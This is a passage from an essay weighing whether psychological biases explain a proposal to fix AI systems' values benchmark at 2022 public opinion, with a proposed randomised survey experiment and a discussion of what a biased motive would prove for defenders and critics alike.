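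Inertia would lead people to accept whatever developers do by default. A strong sense of loss could explain why someone would campaign to bring back the figures from four years ago, which takes effort and might be costly, but inertia cannot. So if Gal and Rucker are right about most of the evidence, psychology does less to explain the proposal.

### Familiar years and better times

Neither existence bias nor longevity bias would lead people to prefer 2022 to 2021, though longevity bias would lead them to favour the parts of the 2022 snapshot that had hardly changed for decades.

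Mere exposure does not seem to explain the choice of 2022 in particular, because most people in 2026 remember 2019 well too and have had more recent contact with the opinions of 2025. Familiarity could still make a freeze appealing, since people know how the public of 2022 behaved and nobody knows how the public of 2040 will behave. Having a known standard instead of an unknown one may comfort even someone who disliked the opinions of 2022.

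In 2013 Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson described an "end of history illusion". People of all ages said that their personalities, values and tastes had changed a good deal over the past ten years, but expected much less change over the next ten. Somebody under this illusion will underestimate how outdated a permanent benchmark will become, and so underestimate its drawbacks. But the illusion makes the present look like a good date for a freeze, whenever the present is. It would have made a freeze at 2022 attractive in 2022, and it makes a freeze at 2026 attractive now.

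In *The illusion of moral decline* (2023), Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert found that people in many countries believe morality is getting worse, and that people have said so for decades, even though their descriptions of how their contemporaries behave have hardly changed over that time. A defender of 2022 who feels that public values have declined since chatbots arrived might have felt the same about the four years before that. If so, the defender is blaming chatbots for a decline they would have perceived anyway. But the illusion would make almost any earlier date look better than the present, so a defender who rejects 2012 as firmly as 2026 shows little sign of it.

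Bostrom and Ord also mention durability bias, an error in which people overestimate how long they will feel the effects of a future event. Someone who dreads living among people with different values may be right that the change would hurt but overestimate how long it would bother them.

### An experiment with a randomised date

None of these experiments asked anyone to choose a date for a values benchmark. A new experiment could do so using Samuelson and Zeckhauser's method, with the choice set in an imaginary country so that participants do not just repeat their opinions of ChatGPT.

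1. Tell each participant that the country's pollsters asked the public the same ten questions in 2014, 2018, 2022 and 2026. Show the results, shuffling them so that any set of answers is equally likely to appear under any year.
2. Say that chatbots became popular there in 2015, 2019 or 2023, choosing the year at random.
3. Tell some participants that developers already use one of the four polls as their benchmark, again choosing at random. Tell the rest that no benchmark exists yet. Tell everyone that switching would cost nothing.
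4. Ask each participant to choose one poll as the permanent benchmark for the country's AI systems, and to say why.
5. Ask those who chose a middle year whether a slightly older poll would be worse, whether a slightly newer one would be, and what makes theirs the best.

The random assignments separate explanations that run together in the real case.

| Pattern of choices | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
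| The last poll before chatbots, whichever year that is | Concern about AI influence |
| The poll that developers already use | Status quo bias |
| 2022, even where chatbots arrived in 2015 | Attachment to a date from the real world |
| The same set of answers, whatever year they appear under | Agreement with the answers |
| The 2026 poll throughout | A wish for current opinion, or a bias towards the new |

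If nothing influenced participants, about a quarter would pick each of the four polls. Researchers would need about 330 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 25 to 35 per cent. One group with no existing benchmark and four groups with different ones would take about 1,650 people, and the three chatbot dates could be spread evenly among them. Xiao and colleagues had about 60 people for each version of their questions.

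Participants can't feel nostalgic for an imaginary country, so a second part should use real years and record their ages. Nostalgia or familiarity is the natural explanation if sixty-year-olds favour the 1980s and thirty-year-olds favour the 2010s, but not if both groups favour 2022.

The study would be better evidence about the public than about the people who make the proposal, who have probably thought about it for longer. It could also fail to detect mixed motives, because someone who worries about AI influence and also misses 2022 would choose the poll from before the chatbots and give AI influence as the reason.

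### What a biased origin would prove

Even if the study found that most people who choose 2022 do so out of attachment, the date could still be the right one. Someone who is afraid of heights may refuse to cross a bridge that really is unsafe, and inspecting the bridge would show whether it is.

A bias removes the value of someone's conviction as evidence. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that 2022 is the best date. If people feel drawn to 2022 in 80 per cent of cases where it is best and 20 per cent of cases where it is not, learning that they feel drawn to it raises the chance to about 31 per cent. If bias makes them feel drawn to it in 80 per cent of cases whether or not it is best, the chance stays at 10 per cent. Discovering the bias therefore returns our estimate to 10 per cent, but does not lower it further.

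It is also hard to tell from an average whether a bias explains a particular person's choice. In Knetsch's experiment 89 per cent of the students who received mugs kept them, but 56 per cent of students would have chosen the mug anyway. So more than six in ten of those who kept their mugs would probably have done so without any endowment effect, and attributing any one student's choice to ownership would usually have been wrong. An objector who tells a defender of 2022 that loss aversion explains his view is making the same kind of guess with far less information.

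The reversal test partly avoids this because it requires the person to give reasons. If a defender says he chose 2022 because it was the last date before chatbots, and he would choose 2014 for a country where chatbots arrived in 2015, then his choice of date does follow from his reason. Loss aversion may have made that reason more vivid to him, but his opponents still have to answer it.

### Whether the critics favour the new

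Defenders of the freeze can accuse its critics of bias in turn, just as Bostrom and Ord acknowledged that opponents of enhancement could accuse its supporters. Critics of the freeze may think later opinions are better simply because they are later, or may enjoy being on the side of change.

Some evidence suggests that people differ in how they weigh gains and losses. *Heterogeneity of Gain-Loss Attitudes* describes exchange experiments, with 607 people and then another 417, based on the view that some people give gains more weight than losses. In the model above, such a person has a λ below 1. With η = 1 and λ = 0.5, they would exchange the old thing for a new one only three-quarters as good. If most critics of the freeze are like this, they will underrate what an update loses.

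Much the same check applies to critics. Someone who supports tracking should be as willing to follow public opinion when it moves against them as when it moves their way. A critic who is glad that the benchmark would now put support for less immigration at 29 per cent, but would have wanted developers to ignore the 55 per cent of 2024, is using tracking to promote a view about immigration.

If newer opinion is better because it is newer, a critic should also welcome a benchmark based on a reliable forecast of opinion in 2036. Most critics would probably refuse because today's public has not yet been persuaded of those views. That is a good reason, and it shows that they value the public's present agreement more than novelty.

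But several of the biases also favour present agreement. In 2026, existence bias favours the public's current opinions because they exist, the endowment effect because people already hold them, and omission bias because a tracking benchmark would adopt them by default. Each bias therefore gives critics a motive to prefer today's poll, even if they have no preference for novelty.
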